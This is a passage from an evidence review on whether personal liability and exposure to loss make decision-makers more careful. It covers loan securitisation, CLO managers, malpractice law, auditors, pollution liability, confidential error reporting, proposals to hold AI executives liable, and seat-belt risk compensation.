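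He also could not track the borrowers who were refused loans. If they borrowed from lenders outside the rule instead, securitised loans became safer but the risk moved elsewhere. Making the stake compulsory also removed its value as a signal, as one would expect. Before the crisis, B-pieces varied from about 1.5% to 5% of face value, but nearly all those used to meet the new rule were between 10% and 10.6%.

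### Loan funds that a court freed from the rule

Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) are funds that sell bonds and use the money to buy loans made to heavily indebted companies. The 5% rule covered their managers too, until a federal appeals court exempted most of them in February 2018. The court accepted that a manager who picks loans for the fund to buy on the open market never owns them, and so cannot be said to keep part of their risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (2018) put the value of outstanding CLOs at about $500 billion.

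The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, used the ruling to test the rule. If investors valued the managers' stakes, they should have demanded more interest from the freed funds than from those still under the rule, which hold loans made by their own sponsors. The Board found no clear change. One of its comparisons is uninformative because it compares the gap in interest rates before the rule began with the gap after the ruling, and the freed funds were outside the rule in both periods. But a separate before-and-after analysis of the ruling also found no effect.

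The Board also found little change in the funds' visible risks when the rule took effect or when it stopped applying. It looked at their share of very low-rated loans, their average credit rating, the interest their loans paid and the cushion protecting bondholders. Small managers, who would have found a 5% stake hardest to finance, behaved much like large ones.

These results are weak evidence that the stake was useless. The rule had covered these managers for only 14 months, in a calm market. A CLO's contract also limits its share of very low-rated loans, so a reckless manager would choose the most dangerous loans within each rating, and none of the Board's measures would show it. American banks with single liability had also looked no riskier than their neighbours in 1928, but later failed more often. CLOs have not been through a long downturn since the 2008 crisis.

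Some managers still keep a stake voluntarily. Among 681 American CLOs issued between 2018 and 2023, those whose managers kept a stake paid about 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points less interest than similar funds without one. The lower interest may reflect better management, but these funds could also sell to European investors, whose own rules require a stake.

### How a stake can be hollowed out

A sponsor can hold 5% of a deal but bear much less of the risk. The simplest way is to hedge by buying a contract that pays out if the bonds default. American law forbids sponsors from hedging the stake they must keep. If a deal relies on B-piece buyers to meet the rule, the law now also makes them hold their bonds for at least five years, which prevents the quick resale that Ashcraft and his co-authors found.

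CLO managers have also found a way to have outsiders pay for the stake. A separate company buys the bonds that the rule requires someone to keep, using money from pension funds or rich families, while the manager puts in little or nothing. The Financial Stability Board reports that such companies are common in America and Europe. A loss that falls on a pension fund seems unlikely to make the manager careful, though some people in the industry told the Board that these companies do not weaken the manager's incentives.

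Fees can then outweigh the money the manager still has at risk. Suppose a manager runs a $500 million fund, so the 5% stake is $25 million. She invests $1 million of that and outsiders provide the rest. She earns 0.4% of the fund each year, or $2 million, so she earns back everything she could lose within six months. If choosing weaker loans lets her launch a second fund of the same size, she gains even if she loses her whole stake. If she had paid the full $25 million herself, she would need more than 12 years of fees to recover it.

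A large stake can create a different problem if its owner also decides when to admit a loss. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) studies 198 deals backed by short-term loans on buildings that the borrowers planned to renovate or fill with tenants. For tax reasons, the sponsors of these deals have to keep all the riskier bonds, so their stake averages about 18%. Despite this stake, many of the loans relied on optimistic forecasts of rents and prices, and by 2024 between 8% and 13% were delinquent, depending on the type of deal.

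Outside investors have lost little so far, because sponsors often buy troubled loans back at full price. But sponsors also have a selfish reason to keep a pool looking healthy. If the loans' recorded value falls below about 1.2 times the value of the bonds that outsiders hold, interest that would have gone to the sponsor goes to the outsiders instead. In one deal sponsored by the lender Arbor, 42 of the 59 loans had been given new terms by June 2025, but only five had been marked down after a new appraisal. Broxterman and colleagues put that deal's ratio of recorded loan value to outsiders' bonds at 1.21. They estimate that reappraising all 42 loans could cut the recorded value by more than $275 million, lowering the ratio to about 1.02.

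Sponsors that also controlled the firms handling their loans changed loan terms and bought loans back more often, and recorded fewer defaults. This fits the prediction that people with more to lose have more reason to hide bad news, although the motive is inferred from the sponsors' incentives, without direct evidence. The practice leaves bondholders dependent on the sponsor's ability to keep funding troubled loans, which would be hardest in a crisis.

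### Indian loan officers on different pay schemes

In most of these studies, someone chose whether to keep a stake or which loans to keep it in. The economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper avoided this selection problem in an experiment published in 2015. They gave loan officers from Indian banks real loan applications from small businesses whose later repayment the researchers knew, and varied how they paid the officers for their decisions.

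In one experiment, some loan officers earned a commission for every loan they approved. They approved more loans and rated the applications as less risky than officers did when their pay depended on repayment. Under another scheme, officers earned a reward for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid and lost money for approving one that had defaulted. They examined the applications more thoroughly and made more profitable choices. Koudijs and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that more liability led to more screening and safer loans.

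The reward for a good loan rose along with the penalty for a bad one, so we cannot attribute the whole effect to the penalty. But officers made less effort when the researchers shielded them from part of the loss, which suggests that the penalty mattered. Paying officers months later also weakened the effect, which suggests that deferred bonuses may be less effective. The sums were small and no bank's money was at risk, but the experiment is still the clearest evidence here of an incentive effect on lenders. The commission's effect on the risk ratings also suggests that exposure can change which dangers people notice, as well as how much they care about them.

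### Fund managers who invest in their own funds

Since 2005, American mutual funds have had to disclose roughly how much their managers invest in them. Ajay Khorana, Henri Servaes and Lei Wedge studied the first disclosures in a 2007 paper. Almost half of the managers had some of their own money in their funds, usually a modest amount. Funds whose managers owned more did better afterwards, by about 0.03 percentage points a year for each additional 0.01% of the fund the manager owned.

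A manager's gain on her own stake can hardly explain this. A manager with $200,000 in a $1 billion fund owns 0.02% of it, so by that estimate the fund should earn an extra 0.06% a year. That is worth $600,000 to all the investors together but only $120 to her, and few people would work much harder for that. A more likely explanation is that managers invest in funds they expect to do well. Khorana and his co-authors found larger stakes in funds that had already performed better.

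An effect on risk is easier to believe, because the same manager would lose $60,000 if the fund fell 30%. Linlin Ma and Yuehua Tang reported in 2019 that managers with larger stakes took less risk, especially when they would otherwise have been tempted to gamble, for instance to catch up after a bad start. This is the opposite of what happened at the banks in 2008. The difference may be partly because ordinary mutual funds borrow very little, so a manager who owns part of one bears her full share of any loss instead of leaving some of it to creditors.

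Cautious managers may still be more likely to invest in their own funds. Researchers would have a better test if a fund company began requiring every manager to invest a fixed share of her savings. They could then follow the same managers before and after the change, including those who would never have chosen to invest.

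## Does personal liability make doctors, auditors and companies safer?

A fund manager with savings in her own fund loses money whenever it does badly, but a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient doesn't automatically lose anything, so the law has to create the exposure by letting the patient sue. To win, American patients must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell short of professional standards and so caused an injury that a court can compensate. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, patients should come to less harm where the threat is stronger. Economists have had many chances to test this because American states keep changing their malpractice laws.

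### How much a careless doctor stands to lose

The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom wrote in a 2015 review on the website Jotwell that about 2% of negligence victims sue and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. On those figures, 600 negligent injuries would lead to 12 claims and 10 payments.

Insurers usually pay malpractice claims. They rarely base a doctor's premium on her own claims record, so a careless surgeon pays about as much as a careful one. Premiums also do not closely follow insurers' losses on doctors as a group. *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?* (2022) estimates that when insurers' payouts and legal costs rise by 10%, premiums rise by only about 4% over the following years.

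Insurance does not remove the exposure entirely. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, point out that a lawsuit still takes up doctors' time, causes them stress and harms their reputations. About 31% of American doctors have been sued, though more than 70% of the suits end without a payment. Doctors bear these burdens whenever a patient sues, which may have little to do with whether they were careless.

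A penalty deters carelessness only if people think care will help them avoid it. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, warn that doctors who see lawsuits as random will not become more careful and may become worse. They add that doctors often know little about the law in their own state and learn about the risk of lawsuits mostly from rumours, anecdotes and political campaigns.

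### Tests that protect the doctor

Doctors who fear lawsuits can protect themselves in ways that do little for patients, which economists call defensive medicine. In its "positive" form, a doctor orders a scan she does not think the patient needs, so that nobody can later accuse her of missing something. In its "negative" form, she avoids risky operations or difficult patients.

Ordering more care may well protect a doctor from lawsuits. A review also titled *Defensive Medicine* describes a study of hospital doctors in which those whose patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those whose patients cost $19,725. The doctors who spent more may also have been more thorough in ways that helped patients, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra spending was waste. Most estimates of the annual cost of defensive medicine in the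 United States lie between $50 billion and $65 billion, which is less than 3% of health spending. But these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what doctors would have done without the fear of a lawsuit.

### Military patients who could not sue

The US military health system offers a way to test whether liability makes doctors safer. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base, but their families and retired service members could. Anyone the military sent to a civilian hospital could also sue.

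Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate what happens when doctors face no threat of a lawsuit. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, they then subtracted the difference between the two kinds of hospital for patients who could sue in either place. For example, if active-duty patients cost $9,000 on base and $10,000 off it, while family members cost $9,500 and $10,000, they would attribute $500 of the $1,000 active-duty gap to the hospitals and the other $500 to immunity from lawsuits.

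The researchers also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). With either method, spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when they could not sue. Patients who could not sue also had 22% less diagnostic testing.

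Active-duty patients' health was no worse by any of the measures used, including deaths over various periods and hospital readmissions. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and they could have missed a small effect on rare errors. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most, so they may be more likely to survive a missed diagnosis. Still, doctors changed their behaviour noticeably, and there was no sign that the extra tests benefited patients.

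The doctors had little of their own money at stake. Families who sued over treatment on a base had to sue the federal government, not the doctor. The study is therefore mainly about how doctors respond to the trouble and disgrace of a malpractice claim. It does not show how they would act if they had to pay the damages themselves.

Liability does not always lead to more treatment, either. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber, in a later study of births in the same system, found more caesarean sections when mothers could not sue. The threat of a lawsuit may have prevented some unnecessary surgery, though Frakes and Gruber again found no effect on the health of mothers or babies.

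### Thirty-seven studies of malpractice and quality

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of whether care is better where doctors face more liability. The studies measured liability in many ways, including insurance premiums, numbers of claims and changes in state law. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table because they measured several outcomes.

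| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as injuries to the baby | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that more liability, at least in its present form, is not associated with better care. But Sage and Underhill, in an editorial published with the review, point out that 21 of its 37 studies measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance. Because careless doctors attract more claims, researchers may find the most lawsuits where care is worst, and this can cancel out any improvement in care that lawsuits cause.

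Studies of changes in the law avoid most of this problem, but they often have too little data to detect a modest change in a rare outcome. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, argues that the review treats uncertain results as evidence of no effect. By his reading, the estimates in all but one of the studies of legal reforms were consistent with worse care after liability fell. A very imprecise estimate is also consistent with better care, which weakens his point, and he was arguing for a higher limit on damages in California. But he is right that many of these studies could not have ruled out a harmful effect.

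### States that capped damages

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best evidence that liability protects patients. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could win for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black used records from 1999 to 2010 to compare hospitals in these states with hospitals in 26 states without such a change. They combined 22 indicators of preventable harm, such as infections, bedsores and objects left inside patients after surgery. Each is rare, so combining them made a general decline in care easier to detect.

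In a 2020 draft that Needleman describes, preventable harm rose by 16% in the states that adopted caps, and malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. An earlier draft had put the rise in harm at 10% to 15%. The increase was gradual and broadly similar across the five states. It consisted mostly of nonfatal injuries, which may explain why studies of death rates usually find no effect.

Insurers were already paying most of the damages, so it is unclear why a cap would have such a large effect. Hospitals might be the reason, because many pay claims from their own funds and decide how much to spend on preventing infections or checking equipment. If hospitals slowly cut this spending after a cap, that would explain the gradual decline that Zabinski and Black found. In that case, the hospital's exposure mattered more than the individual doctor's.

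Zabinski and Black took their measures from billing records, and doctors who are less afraid of lawsuits might record complications more fully, so recorded harm could have risen even if actual harm did not. They also acknowledge that some other change in the five states could have caused the increase. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, used similar measures and found no decline in quality after caps, though they had a much smaller sample of hospital records.

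Frakes and Jena did find signs of better care when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, care improved in areas where it had been poor, but there was no detectable change where it was already good. This fits the idea that liability works best when it makes clear what people should do differently, whereas a cap changes only the size of the penalty.

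Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose research the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, conclude from more than a hundred findings that caps on damages generally do not make patients worse off. Several good studies found no effect on deaths, one found more deaths from medical complications, and two found fewer accidental deaths. Caps also seem to attract doctors to a state in some circumstances. Patients may therefore get slightly less careful treatment but find a doctor sooner, and a study of overall death rates would combine the two effects. So Zabinski and Black may be right that lower liability leads to more mistakes, even if caps do not raise the death rate. But several other studies found no decline in care, so the case for deterrence should not depend on theirs alone.

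### Auditors who protected their homes and savings

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, lenders and others who rely on them. In a traditional British partnership, each partner could lose their house and savings because of another partner's negligence. Since 2001, British audit firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships, which protect the personal assets of partners who were not at fault.

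Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, give the example of a firm with $50 million of its own that loses a lawsuit for $150 million. In the old kind of partnership, all the partners could have to pay the remaining $100 million from their personal wealth. In the new kind, they still lose everything they have in the firm, but only the negligent partner can lose his personal wealth as well.

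This might make audits worse, because partners have less reason to watch one another or to pay for good training. It might also make audits better, because an auditor can now protect his home by doing his own work properly. In the old partnership, a careless colleague could ruin him even if he was careful. Theory does not determine which effect is larger.

Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits between 1999 and 2008 by 95 firms, of which 38 switched to limited liability and 57 kept unlimited liability. They compared each firm that switched, before and after the change, with the firms that did not. They measured audit quality by how often auditors qualified their approval of the accounts or added a warning, for example that a company might not survive, and by signs that companies had manipulated their profits. Neither measure changed significantly. Clients also did not leave or demand lower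 fees, though one would expect them to if they had thought the audits were getting worse.

The protection was valuable because many partners probably had most of their wealth outside their firms. Partners typically had between £100,000 and £400,000 invested in their firms but received between £150,000 and £500,000 every year. All 14 firms that answered a questionnaire about their reasons for switching said they wanted to protect partners' outside wealth.

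The firms' mix of clients did change. Companies with publicly traded shares are riskier clients because more people rely on their accounts and may sue. At firms that switched, these companies' share of fees rose by 2.7 percentage points from an average of about 6%. The firms' clients also had somewhat more debt. Partners with less to lose apparently accepted riskier work but did it about as carefully as before. The risk to the public may not have increased, because another firm would otherwise have audited the same companies.

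The firms chose whether and when to switch, so the comparison is less convincing than if the change had been imposed on a random half of them. The measures are also better at detecting ordinary problems than rare ones, since an enormous fraud that goes undetected for years may leave the auditor's reports looking normal. Negligent partners gained no new protection, so the study mainly tests the effect of making auditors liable for their colleagues' mistakes, rather than their own.

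Evidence from China bears more directly on auditors' liability for their own mistakes. Lennox and Li describe research by Michael Firth and colleagues, who found that Chinese auditors in partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely to qualify their approval than those in limited companies, which protected even negligent partners. From 2010, Chinese audit firms had to give up that protection and become partnerships in which negligent auditors were personally liable without limit. *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour*, by He, Pan and Tian, reports that auditors qualified their approval more often after the change. This fits the hypothesis, but the extra warnings were not necessarily useful, because auditors can issue unnecessary ones to protect themselves, much as doctors can order unnecessary scans.

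### Parent companies and toxic waste

Companies can be exposed to liability or protected from it in much the same way as people. A large company often owns its factories through subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. If a subsidiary pollutes a site and cannot pay to clean it up, it is judgment-proof, and somebody else has to pay unless the parent company can be held liable.

Some US federal appeals courts used to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution more readily than others did. In 1998, the Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *United States v. Bestfoods*, giving parent companies more protection in the regions where courts had been strictest. The ruling made little difference in other regions, so researchers can use them as a comparison.

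Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where their parents gained protection from liability for clean-up costs. The subsidiaries invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, but did not produce more. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. One would expect this, because a protected parent saves little by preventing pollution if its subsidiary could not pay for the clean-up.

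This is some of the clearest evidence that reducing exposure makes a decision-maker more dangerous to others. The Supreme Court imposed the change, the effect appears where theory predicts it, and Akey and Appel identify what the companies did differently. But the money at stake was the companies', and a manager who decided against new equipment may have had little of her own at risk. Emissions are also an indirect measure of harm, since the same amount of a chemical can do far more damage near a town than in a desert.

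Companies may also shield themselves from liability through subsidiaries. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies between parent and subsidiary was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The layers may not have caused the extra emissions, since a company may deliberately put its dirtiest factories furthest from the parent.

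Liability's effect on polluters is easier to see than its effect on doctors, perhaps because factory owners can work out in advance what a filter costs and how much liability it saves them. Doctors usually make mistakes without intending to save anything, and most have strong reasons to avoid harming a patient even without liability.

### Builders and engineers today

Modern laws mostly threaten bad builders with losing money or the right to work, rather than with death as Hammurabi's laws did. China has one of the strictest rules. Since 2014, the project leaders at the developer, surveyor, designer, contractor and supervising firm have been personally responsible for a building's quality throughout its intended life, even after they change jobs or retire. They must sign a commitment to this, and a permanent plaque on the building displays their names. If the building proves seriously defective,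 they can face fines, loss of their professional registration or prosecution.

The plaque makes it easier to trace an old mistake to the people responsible. But an engineer who is 60 when she designs a building meant to last 50 years has little to fear from a defect that appears in its last decade.

The rule's effect would be difficult to measure. It applied across the country, and the government began a two-year campaign of building inspections at about the same time, so any improvement might be due to the inspections. Most of the buildings are also too new to show the slow failures that lifelong responsibility is supposed to prevent. A researcher could compare projects that began shortly before and after the rule, but would probably have to rely on early defects such as cracks and leaks.

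England lengthened builders' liability after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, owners can sue over dangerous defects for up to 30 years after a home is completed if it was finished before the relevant part of the Act took effect, and for up to 15 years if it was finished later. Courts can also make a builder's associated companies pay, which matters because developers often set up a separate company for each project and leave it with few assets. This power is close to the reverse of the *Bestfoods* ruling, so it should make developers more careful. The 30-year period, however, applies only to homes that were already finished, so it cannot have changed how they were built. It can only make more money available for repairs and give owners of the responsible companies a reason to fix defects before they hurt anyone.

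### Mistakes that nobody reports

Most serious errors in hospitals have more than one cause. A nurse may give the wrong drug because two bottles look alike, the ward is short of staff and the computer produces so many warnings that people ignore them. Punishing her fixes none of these problems. Safety researchers therefore argue that the most useful thing she can do after a mistake is report it, and that she is less likely to do so if reporting could end her career. Sage and Underhill write that many doctors experience malpractice claims almost as criminal accusations, which makes them less open.

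The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, shows what nurses fear. In 2017 she gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. She admitted the mistake at once. She lost her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Nursing organisations warned that others would now hide their errors, but we can't tell from one case whether they did.

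Better evidence comes from Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units. She expected well-run units to make fewer drug errors, but those with better leadership had recorded more. Their staff were more willing to discuss mistakes, so they probably reported a larger share of them. The sample is small, but the finding matters for research on liability because a drop in reported errors after a new penalty could mean that people are being more careful or only that they are hiding more mistakes.

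Aviation has gone furthest in giving up punishment in exchange for information about mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood their instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

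The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, soon created one. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. Its analysts alert airlines, airports or the FAA to urgent dangers. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it still records the violation but does not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they sent NASA a report within ten days.

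This protection covers only unintentional violations, and it does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found guilty of another violation in the previous five years. A pilot therefore gains little by planning to break a rule and report it afterwards.

There is good evidence that such promises produce more reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that aviation staff could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. By the figures usually cited, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of mistakes is very unlikely to have risen sixtyfold, so the old system must have been missing nearly all of them.

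It is harder to show that more reports mean fewer crashes. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines also introduced better simulators, more reliable engines and devices that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Nor can researchers calculate an accident rate from the reports, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. The case for confidential reporting rests on particular dangers that people found and fixed because of a report, and on the reasonable assumption that pilots are safer when they know about such dangers.

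In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system tried something similar with patients, admitting errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 for every 100,000 patient visits, according to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, and fewer claims do not prove that patients were safer. But the results suggest that hospitals can be more open without causing a large increase in lawsuits. Sage and Underhill favour making hospitals responsible instead of individual doctors, partly because a hospital can change the procedures that led to an error.

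Supporters of personal penalties can reply that none of this requires leniency towards recklessness, and safety researchers mostly agree. The psychologist James Reason argued for a "just culture", in which people can safely report honest errors but are still punished for taking risks they know are unacceptable. Three Northwest Airlines pilots who flew passengers while drunk in 1990 all went to prison.

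Deciding which acts are reckless is difficult. Vaught had overridden the safeguards on a drug cabinet and missed several warnings. Prosecutors treated this as recklessness, while many nurses regarded it as a normal shortcut on a busy ward. If people cannot predict which acts a court will consider reckless, even those who made an honest mistake have a reason to stay silent.

Taleb and Sandis could accept confidential reporting, because it leaves people with some personal risk. Danish air traffic controllers are not aboard the planes they direct, and the 2001 law reduced what they stood to lose from a mistake, but they still had their reputations to protect and could be punished for recklessness.

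### Proposals for AI executives

In the autumn of 2026, several writers proposed using liability to make artificial intelligence (AI) companies more careful. Tsetis (2026), in *Giorgos Tsetis*, an opinion article by a co-founder of a hair supplement company who has invested in the AI developers Anthropic and xAI, argues that companies treat fines as just another expense, while personal liability makes executives look for dangers that are not on any checklist. He would punish executives who knowingly release a system with serious risks, ignore their safety teams or hide problems, but not every executive whose product fails. He rejects the objection that this would stifle innovation, saying that legal responsibility helped his own company win customers' trust. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, goes further and wants the heads of AI companies to face prison, as drunk drivers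 do, if they press ahead without necessary safeguards. He would prefer sensible regulation but does not trust the current federal government to provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, discusses a different proposal, which would make companies pay for any harm they cause even if they were not negligent. He warns that this might not work, could discourage developers from releasing AI models openly, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Tsetis and Baker rely on personal experience and analogy, but evidence from other fields supports their focus on knowing recklessness more than it supports punishing executives for every bad outcome.

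## Do people take more care when their own or their family's lives are at stake?

Doctors and auditors can insure against much of what they would lose by making a mistake, but drivers cannot pass on the loss of their own lives. If personal risk makes people more careful, the effect should be easy to see among drivers.

The economist Gordon Tullock turned this idea into a thought experiment. According to Cafe Hayek's *Promoting Safe Driving* (2007), he said a government could best reduce traffic deaths by mounting a steel dagger on every steering column, pointing at the driver's heart. Michael Munger adds that in the earliest version the tip was an inch from the driver's chest. A reader's comment under Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (2023) says some people credit the dagger idea to another economist, Armen Alchian.

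Most people would probably drive very gently in such a car, but that would not necessarily save lives. If the spike made each crash ten times as likely to kill the driver, crashes would have to fall by 90% just to keep driver deaths the same. Any fall in crashes would benefit pedestrians, but a careful driver could still die because somebody else ran into her.

Motorcycles are the nearest thing to Tullock's spike on real roads. According to US government figures, a motorcyclist is nearly 30 times as likely to die per mile travelled as someone in a car. Yet about a third of the motorcyclists involved in fatal crashes were speeding, compared with about a fifth of the car drivers in such crashes. People who enjoy risk are more likely to buy a motorcycle, so this doesn't show that danger makes people reckless. The same person may well ride a motorcycle more carefully than she drives a car. A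 fair test needs a change in danger that drivers did not choose.

### Seat belts and careless driving

Many governments have ordered carmakers to install safety devices, though none has ordered spikes. If drivers take more care when driving is more dangerous, they should take less care when a seat belt protects them, which would cancel some of the belt's benefit. Researchers call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

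The name comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied the first American car safety rules, which dated from 1966 and required seat belts and other equipment. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He concluded, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". People in cars were more likely to survive a crash, but there were more crashes, and more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. On these results, careless driving cancelled the whole gain. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman more cautiously described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

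In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman criticizes his own method, calling the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He says his critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules and disagree only about how much. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the same model with better data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of careless driving.

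Mandatory seat belt laws later provided a better test because American states passed them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and by the late 1990s only New Hampshire had no such law. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, studied the years 1983 to 1997 and counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if more pedestrians die when more drivers wear belts, the drivers have probably become less careful.

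Cohen and Einav found no clear evidence that wearing seat belts makes people drive less carefully. In a simple comparison between states, more people outside cars died per mile driven where belt use was higher, but people may wear belts because their roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths outside cars. When they used only the changes in belt use that resulted from new laws, they found no clear effect on these deaths in either direction. They think some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in his later work, found careless driving because they had not allowed for people's reasons for wearing belts.

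This result does not rule out a modest amount of careless driving. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising belt use by a tenth cuts deaths inside cars by about 1.3%, or about 455 of the 35,000 such deaths each year. For the 5,000 people killed outside cars each year, the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.8% to a rise of 2%. A 2% rise would mean about 100 extra deaths, enough to offset about a fifth of the lives saved. One of their calculations also shows about 9% more deaths outside cars in states that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. The increase disappeared when they used plain death rates instead of logarithms, and they could not explain it.

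Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019. They found that stricter laws, which let police stop drivers for a seatbelt offence alone, reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no increase in deaths outside cars. But when they gave larger states more weight, three out of four versions of the analysis showed an increase in these deaths after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement.

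Careless driving could also kill people inside cars, reducing the benefit of belts. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that studies of crashes find that wearing a belt reduces deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations find a reduction of around 10%. They attribute the difference partly to belted drivers taking more risks and partly to careful people being more likely to wear belts.

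Some of that difference, though, arises because the laws persuaded only some people to start wearing belts. Before the laws, about 30% of people in the front seats wore them, and a strict law raised this by about 22 percentage points, so even a belt that halves the wearer's risk could not halve a state's deaths. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, as crash tests suggest, and nobody drove differently, deaths inside cars should have fallen by about 11%. They fell by 5% to 9%, so between a fifth and just over half of the expected reduction did not occur.

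Careless driving may explain some of the missing gain, but the most reckless drivers may also have kept ignoring the law. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, more pedestrians should have died, and most of the estimates show no such increase. Careless driving therefore probably offsets well under half of the benefit of seat belts, and perhaps almost none of it.

Results for other devices vary more. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster, which would have offset the benefit completely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* similarly reports that Formula One cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, but about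 as many drivers were killed or hurt. However, research on cyclists mostly finds no link between wearing a helmet and riding dangerously.

Newer driver-assistance systems, which can brake automatically or warn drivers who drift out of their lane, reduce accidents even after any change in how people drive. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) followed every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. Carmakers often added these systems to the expensive version of a model several years before the cheaper ones, so the researchers could compare nearly identical cars with and without them. The systems cut accidents by 11% to 14%, and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third.

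Drivers may give up more safety when they can feel a device working and have something to gain from speed. A racing driver gains from every second saved, and good brakes let her brake later at each corner. A seat belt changes very little that an ordinary driver would notice. Before the belt laws, someone in a car died about once in every 45 million miles of driving, so the chance of a death on a ten-mile trip was about one in 4.5 million, which is too small for anyone to feel it halve. The weak response to belts suggests that people fail to adjust their care to large changes in exposure when those changes are hard to notice. It does not show that drivers would ignore a spike, which would be in front of them the whole time.

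Taleb and Sandis also expect crashes to filter out bad drivers, but this happens very slowly. Roughly one American driver in 8,500 dies in a crash each year. A driver ten times as likely to die as the average would still have about a 95% chance of surviving 40 years on the road. A court can remove a drunk driver much sooner by taking away her licence, even if she hasn't killed anyone.

### Private pilots and airline pilots

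Private and airline pilots both risk their own lives when they fly, but their safety records are very different. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, counts roughly one fatal accident, or slightly fewer, per 100,000 hours of general aviation. General aviation covers most civilian flying outside airlines and charter companies.

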